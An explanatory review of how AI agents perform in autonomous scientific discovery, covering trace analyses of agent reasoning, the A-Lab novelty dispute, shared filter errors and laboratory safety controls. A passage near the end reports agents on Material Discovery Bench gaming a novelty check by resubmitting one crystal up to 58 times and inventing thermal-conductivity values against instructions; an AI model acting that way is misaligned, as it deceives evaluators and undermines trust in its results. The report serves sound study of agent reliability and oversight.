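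The agent ignored evidence in 68% of traces and made an untested claim in 53%. It revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

In one run, Claude proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester. A simulated spectrum of that ester had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the same ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can be wrong. In another run, it obtained a list of 20 possible structures, including the correct one, but kept guessing structures without using the list.

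Agents generally did better on workflows than on tasks that require hypotheses. With ReAct, Claude scored 100% on building surfaces but 42% on the easier set of unknown molecules, and its score for metal ions fell from 60% to 28% as the number of possible ions grew. But Claude also scored 73% on the resistor networks, which require hypotheses, and zero on the two hardest microscope tasks, which count as workflows.

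### How much the percentages show

The 68% sounds worse than it is. It counts runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, according to *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* in Science News, so a run with one unused result counts the same as a run with ten. Every tool response also counted as evidence, apparently even the reply to a routine request such as saving a file. That may be why the rate was highest in workflows, at 82%, compared with 60% in hypothesis-driven tasks.

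The labelling may also have missed some links. Claude read each trace 20 messages at a time, and runs on the metal-ion task averaged 39 messages, so a result that the agent used much later could look ignored. Three experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels and links, slightly more than they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the links Claude drew were right, but weaker evidence that it found them all, because the experts judged only the links it had drawn.

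The 26% needs a different caution. It is a share of all the traces, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it does not measure how often agents respond to a contradiction. Science News reports it as if it did. The share of traces with an unresolved contradiction is closer to the point:

| Share of traces in which the agent… | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
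| ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| made an untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Claude was the best of the three at most tasks, but it ignored evidence in the most traces. It also made the most tool calls, so it had more results to ignore. Revision followed ability more closely, with Claude revising its hypotheses about twice as often as the older GPT-4o. The appendix text gives much lower revision rates, 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, but the rates in the table fit the overall revision rate of 26% far better.

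There are also no traces from chemists doing the same tasks to serve as a baseline, so nobody can say how far below a trained scientist these agents fall. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that people don't spontaneously look for evidence against their own ideas either, and learn to do so through training.

### Is it the model or the scaffold?

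Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone will not fix these problems. They report in their abstract that the base model accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance in success and the scaffold for 1.5%.

The 41.4% is the share attributed to estimated reasoning ability alone. The researchers estimated each language model's abilities from its answers to 20 to 29 multiple-choice reasoning questions in each area and a separate set on factual knowledge. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from these estimates, the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that this statistical model explained, and the area and difficulty of the task for 30.1%. An appendix combines reasoning and knowledge and attributes 45.2% to the language model as a whole. Other versions of the analysis give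 between 31% and 46%.

Shares like these depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. Their versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released more than a year apart, while both scaffolds are simple loops around the same tools. Testing three similar models in two very different scaffolds could have produced the opposite result.

The analysis also estimated a single effect of the scaffold across all models, although the effect differed between models. GPT-OSS-120B scored zero on building surfaces with ReAct and 100% with tool calling. It often produced malformed requests, which may explain the difference. On the easier unknown molecules, Claude scored 42% with ReAct and 25% with tool calling. Opposite effects largely cancel out in an average, so the 1.5% is a poor guide to how much a scaffold matters for a particular model.

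In another experiment, the researchers started agents partway through an earlier run, with its steps already in their history, and let them continue. On the spectra and metal-ion tasks, agents given nearly all of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time. When the task was to train a prediction program, they succeeded at least 40% of the time. Agents that had gone wrong on a hypothesis-driven task therefore rarely recovered, though in the metal-ion task the failed run had also used up part of a limited sample, which made recovery harder.

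### Four successes in a row

A success rate can hide how unreliable an agent is when somebody needs it to work every time. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that k runs all succeed is

P(all k succeed) = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds half the time has about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of succeeding four times in a row, and about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four runs. The same agent can therefore look very poor or very good depending on which number a paper reports. To succeed four times in a row 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of almost 99% on each run.

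Ríos-García and colleagues found that the chance of every run succeeding dropped below 5% by the fourth to sixth run on the spectra and metal-ion tasks. They drew the earlier runs for this experiment from tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time, because they needed both successes and failures. The chance of repeated success falls fast on such tasks. By contrast, an agent that always solved half of its tasks and never solved the rest would have an average success rate of 50% but would still succeed four times in a row on half of them.

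Runs can also repeat the same mistake, as the restarted catalyst agents in Liverpool did about platinum. Four matching answers are then weaker evidence than they would be if the runs' errors were independent.

### Shuffled results

When an agent is searching for candidates, researchers can test more directly whether it learns from its results by giving it false ones. Gupta and colleagues did this with an agent that looked for genes with a strong effect on some property of a cell, such as its production of an immune signal. Each of their five datasets covered more than 18,000 genes. The agent picked 128 genes in each of five rounds and received the results after each round. In the comparison runs, the researchers shuffled the results among the genes, so a gene with a strong effect might appear to have none. An agent that learned from its results should have done worse in these runs.

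These are the numbers of genes with a strong effect that each model found among its 640 picks, averaged over the five datasets:

| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

Random picks found about 30. Qwen did no better than that even with true results, so shuffling them could not have lowered its count much. Claude found far more than random picking, and just as many with shuffled results as with true ones, so its advantage must have come from what it already knew about genes. A simple statistical method that used numerical descriptions of the genes found 84 on average, so the true results did contain something to learn.

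The test is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covered only the gene datasets, not the three sets of molecules used elsewhere in the paper, and the agents had no tools. The abstract of the published version, by Gupta and colleagues, limits the conclusion to open-source models, even though Claude showed the same pattern. All three models are now old.

Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, call it an open question whether language models reliably adapt to results, because recent studies conflict. They tested a range of language models on a similar search for genes, with ten rounds of 100 picks. Their best system, which beat language models working alone, used a language model for only the first three rounds, then switched to a neural network trained on 1,349 earlier experiments of the same kind. This result suggests that language models' existing knowledge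 still helps more than their ability to learn during a search.

Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, ran a test similar to the original one. A language model chose settings for adapting neural networks that solve physics equations. When the researchers swapped the scores among settings the model had already tried, its next proposal changed in every case. Rewriting the scores without changing their values had no comparable effect. A changed proposal is not necessarily better, but the model also beat Bayesian optimization in nearly every comparison. The colour-matching agent described earlier must also have learned from its measurements, since it had no information that it was mixing dyes.

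It is less clear how much language models gain from seeing results repeatedly. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), which covered 36 assays, a language model adjusted a surrogate model and the rule for choosing tests. Its changes to the surrogate improved predictions when the tests were chosen at random. But a language model that received repeated feedback had no detectable advantage over one that made a single recommendation.

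### Where the reasoning breaks down

Researchers avoid the labelling problem if they already know the right answer and can calculate what every experiment would show. For *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built simulated organisms, each with 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. They broke each organism by fixing one gene at high or low activity, or by leaving one signal permanently on. An agent could raise, lower or block the activity of genes and observe the traits. It then had to name the fault and propose a repair. The genes had invented names, so the agent could not get the answer from knowledge of biology.

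Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. A repair can work without a correct diagnosis because changing a gene further along the chain may compensate for the fault.

Agents usually gathered useful evidence but often still failed to diagnose the fault correctly. In 53 of the study's 60 organisms, the available experiments could identify the fault. When experiments could rule out rival explanations, agents ran at least one of them in 91% of sessions, but they diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of the sessions where they did so. They typically ran another 16 experiments after the first such result, so they had time to act on it. In one session, three results in a row counted against the gene the agent suspected, but it still named that gene 14 experiments later. The 91% figure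 somewhat overstates the strength of the agents' evidence, since a result that rules out one rival may leave others.

Gogleva and colleagues then gave seven models the same experimental records with different amounts of help. When given two possible causes and what each predicted for every experiment, the models chose the correct cause 88–100% of the time. Without the predictions, they were right 51–74% of the time. All seven also readily gave up a hypothesis when they saw a single contrary result beside the two predictions. So agents often keep a wrong hypothesis because they have not worked out that a result contradicts it. The agent with the isopropyl ester, however, stated the contradiction and overrode it.

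Models can also change course too easily. When two causes predicted almost the same result, the models correctly said only 30–53% of the time that the result could not distinguish between the causes. Most often they chose the cause whose prediction was numerically closer, and in 5 to 13 of 43 cases this made them abandon their hypothesis without good reason.

The agents were also poor at choosing experiments that could distinguish between the explanations. About 24% of the experiments they chose could do so, compared with 19% of random choices. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in weaker models, which could update their beliefs but struggled to design experiments that would distinguish between hypotheses.

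Agents that both raised and lowered the faulty component diagnosed it correctly in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% for agents that changed it in only one direction. Testing in both directions may make the cause easier to see, or agents may do it when they already suspect the right gene. A scaffold that required testing in both directions in some runs but not in others could show which explanation is right.

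Some researchers are building scaffolds that make agents track their beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that ties every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. In its tests, an agent explicitly revised its beliefs with the protocol but not with planning alone. *EvoSCM* (2026) has the agent maintain a causal model that it can test and revise. These results count against the view that scaffolds make little difference, at least to whether an agent records a revision. They don't show whether the revisions are right, because the agent assigns its own degrees of belief under the protocol.

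Gogleva and colleagues tested models both older and newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but none is among the strongest today. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested the more recent GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 and found that rearranging the same evidence changed their stated beliefs only slightly. That is encouraging, but older models were already fairly good at this part of the job, weighing evidence that somebody else has written out.

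### Does a correct answer need a tidy trace?

An agent's reasoning may not matter when it is searching for candidates. A stable alloy is still stable if the agent that proposed it ignored a result, and the repairs to the simulated organisms worked even though the diagnoses were wrong. However, Ríos-García and colleagues argue that a correct answer reached this way does not reliably predict how the agent will do on the next problem. The reasoning also matters directly when the agent's explanation determines what it tests next or is itself the finding.

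A trace is not a reliable guide to an agent's reasoning, however. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, point out that two agents can produce the same trace and answer from one dataset even though only one would change its answer if the data changed. Telling them apart requires changing the data and running the agents again.

Researchers tested agents based on Claude models on 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. The agents answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without any data. The researchers then removed the evidence for the right answer from the files, or reversed it so that it supported a different answer. Only 41% of the original answers were both correct and responsive to these changes. One agent, asked to name the gene that identifies a certain type of cell, noticed that the best-known one was missing from the data but gave it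 as the answer anyway.

Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of why the agents often didn't follow the reversed evidence. On ten of the questions, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed it from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently interpret the data, but often relied on prior knowledge about a familiar gene instead.

An agent that keeps to established knowledge when the data contradict it is not always making a mistake. A biologist whose data contradicted a well-established fact about a cell type would suspect a mislabelled file before doubting the fact. In this experiment she would have been right to distrust the data, since the researchers had altered them. The best response would be to report the conflict. Under Zhang and Li's measure, an agent gets credit for such a warning when the evidence is missing, but when the evidence is reversed, it gets credit only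 for adopting the new answer.

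## How do wrong candidates get through the filters?

Many wrong candidates get through because several filters make the same mistake, so each extra filter removes fewer than people expect. The best-documented case is the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, whose developers reported 41 new compounds in 2023. They have since reduced the count to 36 and explained that they counted a compound as "new" if it was new to their software, even if it was already known to science.

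### What a second filter adds

Even an accurate filter can pass more bad candidates than good ones when most of the candidates are bad. In an invented example, a generator proposes 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are good and 9,900 are bad. A filter that keeps 90% of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones passes 90 good candidates and 495 bad ones. Only about 15% of the survivors are good, although the filter classified about 95% of all the candidates correctly.

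The effect is easiest to follow in odds:

odds after = odds before × (share of good kept ÷ share of bad kept)

If 100 of 10,000 candidates are good, the odds that a candidate is good start at 1 to 99. A filter that passes 90% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones multiplies those odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. A second filter of the same quality multiplies them by 18 again, provided its mistakes are independent of the first filter's. Together, the two filters leave 81 good candidates and about 25 bad ones, so about 77% of the remaining candidates are good.

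A second filter that makes the same errors as the first removes none of the 585 candidates that passed the first. Even a partial overlap in errors lets many bad candidates through. Suppose one in five of the 495 bad candidates that passed the first filter has a flaw that neither filter can detect. The second filter passes all 99 of those and about 20 of the other bad candidates, so only about 41% of the candidates that pass both filters are good.

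### Known compounds that look new

Filters often make the same mistakes because people build them from the same data. In materials science, one large gap in that data is disordered crystals. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms occupy the same kind of position at random. Standard simulations cannot represent a position that is half sodium and half potassium, so databases of computed materials, including the Materials Project, contain only ordered structures, in which each position holds one element.

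Suppose chemists already know a compound in which magnesium and nickel are disordered, and a generator proposes a version in which the two elements alternate in a regular pattern. The proposed version passes the stability filter if its computed energy is low, as it often is, and it passes the novelty filter because no database of ordered structures contains that pattern. But a laboratory that tries to make it may well end up with the disordered compound that was already known.

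Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, measured how often generative models produce ordered versions of known disordered compounds. They used crystal symmetry to match generated structures to disordered "parents" in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a large record of crystals that people have made. Across ten models trained on the same data, the share of structures with a known disordered parent ranged from 3.4% to 14.2%. These figures are minimums, because the database does not contain every disordered compound.

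A stability filter would catch few of them. For two of the models, Yamazaki and colleagues recalculated the energies of the least symmetrical structures with disordered parents. About 80–90% were less than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the convex hull, the default limit in the alloy searches described earlier. Models with built-in crystal symmetry generally produced fewer of these structures, though the best of the other models did slightly better than the worst symmetry-based one.

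One of the ten was Microsoft's MatterGen. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) notes that its developers had tried to guard against the problem with a step for matching ordered structures with disordered ones. MatterGen proposed a tantalum chromium oxide, TaCr₂O₆, and its developers made a disordered version that they reported as new. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that the disordered version has the same structure as a compound first reported in 1971, which contains equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. The known compound was in the reference data for MatterGen's novelty check, and three ordered versions of it were in the training data.

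The two compounds differ in their proportions, and Juelsholt acknowledges that chemists disagree about whether a new proportion within a known family counts as a new material. But his analysis of the X-ray data put the sample's composition closer to the known compound than to the predicted one. The new version also had no advantage in resistance to compression, the property MatterGen was supposed to find. It measured 169 gigapascals, against 181 for the known compound.

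### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab's developers also chose their targets with a chain of filters. They began with compounds in the Materials Project that had no entry in the experimental database and whose computed energy lay on the convex hull or less than 0.01 electronvolts per atom above it. They dropped radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, then any composition that appeared in a handbook or in recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. Of the 432 candidates left, 146 looked stable in air, and the team picked 58 whose ingredients it could easily get.

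Software then proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed and heated the powders. To identify each product, the laboratory used powder X-ray diffraction, which records a pattern of peaks that depends on the arrangement of the atoms. A neural network picked the compounds most likely to be present. Another program carried out Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the sample until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. If the target seemed to make up more than half of the sample, the laboratory stopped working on it. Otherwise it tried another recipe.

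The original article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reported 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. To the team's knowledge, no one had previously reported synthesizing 52 of the targets.

Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected that some of the fitted models looked completely different from the measured patterns, as VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported at the time. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others to examine the results compound by compound. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found these problems among the 36 that the A-Lab's developers had classed as full successes,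 some of which had more than one:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis is not the one predicted | 8 |
| A disordered version is already known, and nothing shows that the sample was ordered | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already in the experimental database | 3 |

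Only one compound, CaFe₂P₂O₉, had none of these problems. Mineralogists described it as a natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its article.

Five of the supposedly new compounds were oxides of lead, antimony and a further metal, such as tin. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986. The A-Lab's main test was X-ray diffraction, which can barely show whether tin and antimony are ordered because they scatter X-rays so similarly. The test therefore could not have distinguished the supposedly new ordered compounds from the known disordered ones.

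In other cases the test could have shown that the predicted ordering was absent. For an oxide of magnesium, manganese and nickel, that ordering would raise one peak from 33% to 59% of the height of the strongest peak. The measured peak was far too low for the ordered structure, but the laboratory still counted the result as a success.

Leeman and colleagues attribute this partly to the software checking only whether the target could explain the pattern. It also needed to check whether known compounds could explain it equally well. Szymanski and colleagues report in their supplement that they trained the refinement program on only eight patterns, all from a single compound, and rewarded it for improving the fit. A better fit does not prove that the compound is the right one, particularly since a less symmetrical model can fit better simply because it has more numbers to adjust.

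The critique also had weaknesses. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published images, which lowered the data's quality, and they did not present their alternative fits as definitive.

Gerbrand Ceder, who heads the Berkeley group, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he supplied more data, which he said confirmed the syntheses, and agreed that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples". He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. VentureBeat describes the new data as evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. Such evidence would not settle the dispute, because an ordered compound and its disordered version can contain the same elements in the same proportions.

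In January 2026, more than two years after publication, the team issued an *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026). The article's title now ends in "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", and its numbers have changed:

| | Original article | Corrected article |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not obtained | 17 | 17 |
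| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Share of recipes that produced their target | 37% | 30% |

The team removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. The researchers reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 successes and judged the other four inconclusive, and reviewers checked this work. The 36 compounds in the critique are a different set, which leaves out partial successes and includes two compounds that people had helped to make.

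The correction is fairly good evidence that the A-Lab made most of the compounds it set out to make. The team, which had the original data, reports in the corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, that each of the 36 patterns could be fitted well only with the target included. But the article counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. It also acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. Both sides can therefore be largely right, because the A-Lab could have made the compounds even if chemists already knew most of them.

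Yamazaki and colleagues' later analysis supports the critics on novelty. Of 35 reported successes, 22 had known disordered parents, including three whose parents Leeman and colleagues had suspected but not found. Using the same method on a sample of 50,000 stable structures from GNoME, Google DeepMind's collection of predicted crystals, Yamazaki and colleagues traced only 0.7% to a known parent. The A-Lab's filters may have made the problem worse by favouring familiar ingredients, since chemists are more likely to have already explored combinations of them.

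The filters also shared errors in their stability calculations. The team had checked its targets against both the Materials Project and a Google DeepMind database, but the two rely on the same kind of calculation. Errors in such calculations probably caused three of the 17 failures. For example, attempts to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists have often made LaMnO₃, but the calculations put it 0.12 electronvolts per atom above the hull, which made the target look more stable than it was.

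The Berkeley group has since built *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), a tool that looks for rival explanations instead of only testing for confirmation. It compares an X-ray pattern with combinations of up to five known compounds and, if several fit, lists them all so that a person or a further measurement can distinguish them. It does not determine how elements share positions, so it cannot settle every question about disorder. By default it also discards known compounds that the Materials Project places more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the hull. It would therefore leave out LaMnO₃, the compound that explained the A-Lab's failure, if the database still gives it the energy that misled the lab.

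### Materials nobody knows how to make

A candidate can also pass every filter because none of them tests the property that matters. Stability calculations compare a finished material with competing materials, but they don't show which ingredients would react to form it or how fast. Slow reactions were the most common reason for failure at the A-Lab, affecting 11 of the 17 targets it failed to make. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relation between a target's computed stability and whether the lab made it, but all the targets were computed to be stable or nearly stable, which would hide any relation that holds over a wider range.

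Some researchers train models to predict whether a material can be made. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) applied such a filter to 554,054 GNoME structures that lie almost exactly on the hull, and 92,310 (about 17%) passed. The filter tests something the energy calculation leaves out, so it may well catch different mistakes. However, it cannot handle compounds in which elements share positions, so adding it would do little to catch mistakes involving disorder.

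The gap looks much wider in *Material Discovery Bench*, a benchmark that the company Discovered Materials published in 2026. Language-model agents searched for electrical insulators that could carry heat out of stacked computer chips. Each candidate needed high thermal conductivity, a low dielectric constant, adequate stiffness and a crystal structure that would hold together when its atoms vibrated. More than 500 candidates passed computational tests for these properties. The agents also had to propose a way to make each material, and only one of their recipes was plausible.

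| Model | Recipes graded | Critically flawed | Possible to try, but unlikely to work | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 160 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 220 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The company says that one material in more than 500 had a plausible route, but the test covered only the recipes that the models wrote. A chemist might find a way to make some of the others, and newer versions of several of these models might write better recipes. A language model also graded the recipes, using criteria written by specialists who reviewed and calibrated its judgements. The company was still trying to make the one promising material when it published the results, so it had not yet confirmed any candidate in the laboratory.

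The benchmark is still useful because it reports the two counts together. A ranking by computational successes alone would put GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5, with 4.0 materials per run against 3.4, and would not show that almost none of the materials came with a usable recipe.

### Searches that find a filter's errors

Even a filter that is right on average can be badly wrong about the candidates a search selects. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have the same true energy, and a surrogate's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 electronvolts per atom. The candidate with the lowest estimate will, on average, look about 0.16 electronvolts per atom better than it is. With only ten candidates, the figure would be about 0.08. A bigger search with the same surrogate therefore tends to make the winner's score less trustworthy. These errors matter most near a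 strict stability limit, as in the alloy searches by Malik and colleagues.

An agent can also get around a filter's rules. In an earlier run of Material Discovery Bench, Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times. A crystal is a repeating block of atoms, and the agent described the same crystal with larger and larger blocks. The novelty check compared only the blocks, so it treated each description as a new material. Claude Opus 5 did this ten times in one run.

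In another run, Fable 5 made 15 submissions in a row with an invented thermal conductivity, although its instructions allowed only measured values. The benchmark was better protected here than in its novelty check, because the grading software recalculates thermal properties instead of relying on the agent's figures, while the novelty check had no second calculation.

### What changes when nobody looks between steps

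Fixed pipelines have all three weaknesses. The A-Lab followed rules people wrote in advance, with no language-model agent in charge, and still reported known compounds as new. A script that ranks structures with a surrogate model will favour those whose scores the surrogate overestimates, just as an agent will. A script also cannot test whether a material can be made unless somebody gives it a way to do so.

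Agents are more likely than scripts to work around a filter. A script may send the same material through a faulty novelty check many times by accident, but an agent can discover that larger blocks pass and keep producing them. Someone reading the submissions as they arrived would probably have noticed long before the fifty-eighth. Agents are also more likely to invent measurements, since a script ordinarily passes on whatever number the simulator returns.

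Mistakes also spread further in a closed loop, whether a script or an agent runs it. The A-Lab recorded which ingredients had reacted with each other and skipped recipes whose outcome it could infer from that record, which removed up to 80% of the possible experiments for some targets. Szymanski and colleagues write that failing to identify a product completely only makes this search less efficient. Misidentifying a product could do more harm, because the laboratory might skip a recipe that would have worked or stop early on a target it had not made. The droplet campaign went wrong similarly when failed measurements entered the record as 180°.

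Checking every step by hand becomes harder as laboratories speed up. The A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day, and Fei and colleagues consider it impractical to analyze every X-ray pattern by hand at the rates such laboratories now reach. People can still check a sample of the results, or only those with a poor fit.

Human reviewers can still miss wrong candidates if they check for the wrong thing. In 2023, people examined the A-Lab's poor fits. When they suspected disorder, they replaced the predicted structure with a disordered version, and if that fitted, they counted the result as a success. In most of those cases, according to Leeman and colleagues, the disordered version was already in the experimental database. The team was checking whether the laboratory had made its target, not whether someone else had already made the compound.

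## What guards against accidents and misuse?

The mistakes described so far mostly waste time and money, but a system that controls equipment or orders materials can do more harm. A run can accidentally damage equipment or hurt someone, an agent can go beyond its task, and a person can use the system to get a harmful result. The best protection against the first two is a limit enforced by separate software or hardware. Some laboratories already have such limits, though the evidence that they work comes mostly from runs in which nothing dangerous happened. The main guards against deliberate misuse are rules about who gets access and what suppliers will sell. A replacement for the US rules on screening synthetic DNA orders was still pending in September 2026.

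### Fixed limits and earned freedom

*Safe-SDL* (February 2026) proposes a way to protect people and equipment in self-driving laboratories, where a language model can write a command that the equipment accepts as valid but that is dangerous to carry out. An experienced chemist might notice a flask getting too hot and step in. The proposal would put several checks between the model and the hardware to do that job when no chemist is in the room.

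One is a fixed operating boundary, an idea from self-driving cars. Before a run, people list the conditions in which the system may work, such as maximum temperatures and pressures, areas that a robot arm must stay out of and materials that must never meet. Each condition becomes a function of the laboratory's state x, which includes temperatures, positions and stocks of materials. The system may act only while

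cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every condition i

For a heater with a limit of 100 °C, c(x) is the temperature minus 100.

Checking only whether the temperature has passed 100 °C could be too late, because equipment may keep warming for a while after the heater switches off. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds control barrier functions, which restrict how fast a system may approach a limit. In the simplest case the rule is

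dT/dt ≤ γ (T_max − T)

where T is the temperature, T_max is the limit and γ is a number that engineers choose. With a limit of 100 °C and γ at 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by up to 4 °C a minute at 60 °C, but only by 0.5 °C a minute at 95 °C. If the agent asks for 2 °C a minute, the request goes through unchanged at 60 °C. At 95 °C the software reduces it to 0.5, the smallest change that satisfies the rule.

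The guarantee holds only if the software has an accurate model of the equipment and enough control over it. If a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, no permitted command will keep the temperature down. *Safe-SDL* would therefore simulate each operation and start the hardware only if the whole simulated run stayed within the limits. In one example, an agent asks to add a catalyst all at once, the simulation predicts dangerous overheating, and the software rejects the command. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst slowly, which passes the check. The paper calls this case documented but doesn't give the date or the reaction.

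*Safe-SDL* would base how closely people supervise a system on the system's record. It has its own scale of autonomy, from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous, which it considers out of reach for now). At the middle levels, a system works alone inside its boundary and consults a person when it nears the edge or meets something new. To gain more autonomy, it has to complete enough operations without an incident, typically hundreds. After an incident or a broken limit, it drops automatically to a level with closer supervision, and it can move up again only after people have found the cause and checked the repair.

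Hundreds of operations without an incident are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. After n similar, independent operations without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, or 1% after 300 operations. At the A-Lab's pace of about 21 experiments a day, a 1% rate would mean an incident about every five days. That may be acceptable if an incident means a spilled sample, but if it could mean an injury, it would be more reasonable to require thousands of incident-free operations. Even those would reveal little about conditions in which the system had never operated.

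Some processes are too fast for a person to intervene. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a heating technique that passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. The protection there has to be physical, such as a cap on the available energy. For high-pressure equipment, a relief valve works even if every computer fails.

*Safe-SDL* has no deployment results of its own. It relies on other systems and on tests in which language models often failed to recognize laboratory hazards. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, still called the safety software "proposed" and listed hardware tests and safety statistics as pending.

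The follow-up does define exactly what counts as close to the edge. It divides the distance from each limit by a fixed scale, s, and takes the smallest result as the safety margin:

m = min{(T_crit − T)/s_T, (F_max − F)/s_F, (d − d_safe)/s_d}

Here T is the temperature, F is the robot's contact force, and d is the robot's distance from protected labware. A robot about to hit a flask has a small margin even if the temperature is fine. If the margin falls below a preset value, or a reading is missing or outdated, the software blocks further actions and starts a safe response.

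Zhang and colleagues plan to test the software by causing faults on purpose. They would count how many dangerous actions it stops and how many harmless ones it stops by mistake, and time how long the equipment takes to reach a safe state. This is the right kind of test, since a laboratory can go a year without an accident because nothing dangerous came up. They also write that chemical, pressure and biological hazards outside the written limits need separate controls and human approval.

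### Approving a plan before anything moves

A person can prevent some accidents by reading an agent's plan before it acts. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes software that makes this possible at large facilities. Many agents choose one action at a time, so nobody sees the whole sequence until it is over. With Osprey, the language model first writes the complete plan, including what each step needs from earlier ones. The operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps before any of them runs.

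Osprey, an AI agent system, runs in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes a live run in which an operator asked, in a single message, how the size of the beam changes as certain magnets open and close. The agent looked up how far the magnets had moved over three days, found the right controls among more than 10,000 channels, wrote a script, and moved the magnets through 30 positions and back. The beam size stayed stable, as it should. The paper reports that the system cut preparation time for a representative task about a hundredfold, even compared with an expert, and stayed within the safety constraints that apply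 to operators.

Plan approval is evidently practical on a working accelerator, but one successful measurement can't show how often an operator would catch a bad plan. A good plan can also lead to bad code. In the magnet measurement, the script did not exist when the plan was ready for review, because it depended on values that the agent looked up during the run. Osprey can pause again so that a person can read the code before it runs.

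Approval is a setting in Osprey, although *Safe-SDL* describes the software as requiring approval before any hardware moves. Operators can turn plan review on or off with a typed command. The Advanced Light Source requires approval for every step that controls the machine, but another facility could install the same software and let it run unattended.

Plan approval also suits a measurement with known steps better than a closed loop, where nobody can list all the tests beforehand. A person can instead approve limits for the whole run, as Aspuru-Guzik and co-workers in Toronto did for the chemical-analysis agent mentioned earlier. The agent drafted limits on the method, sample volume, number of injections and which samples it could use. A researcher approved them and separately switched on the agent's permission to act, after which the agent could choose measurements without asking.

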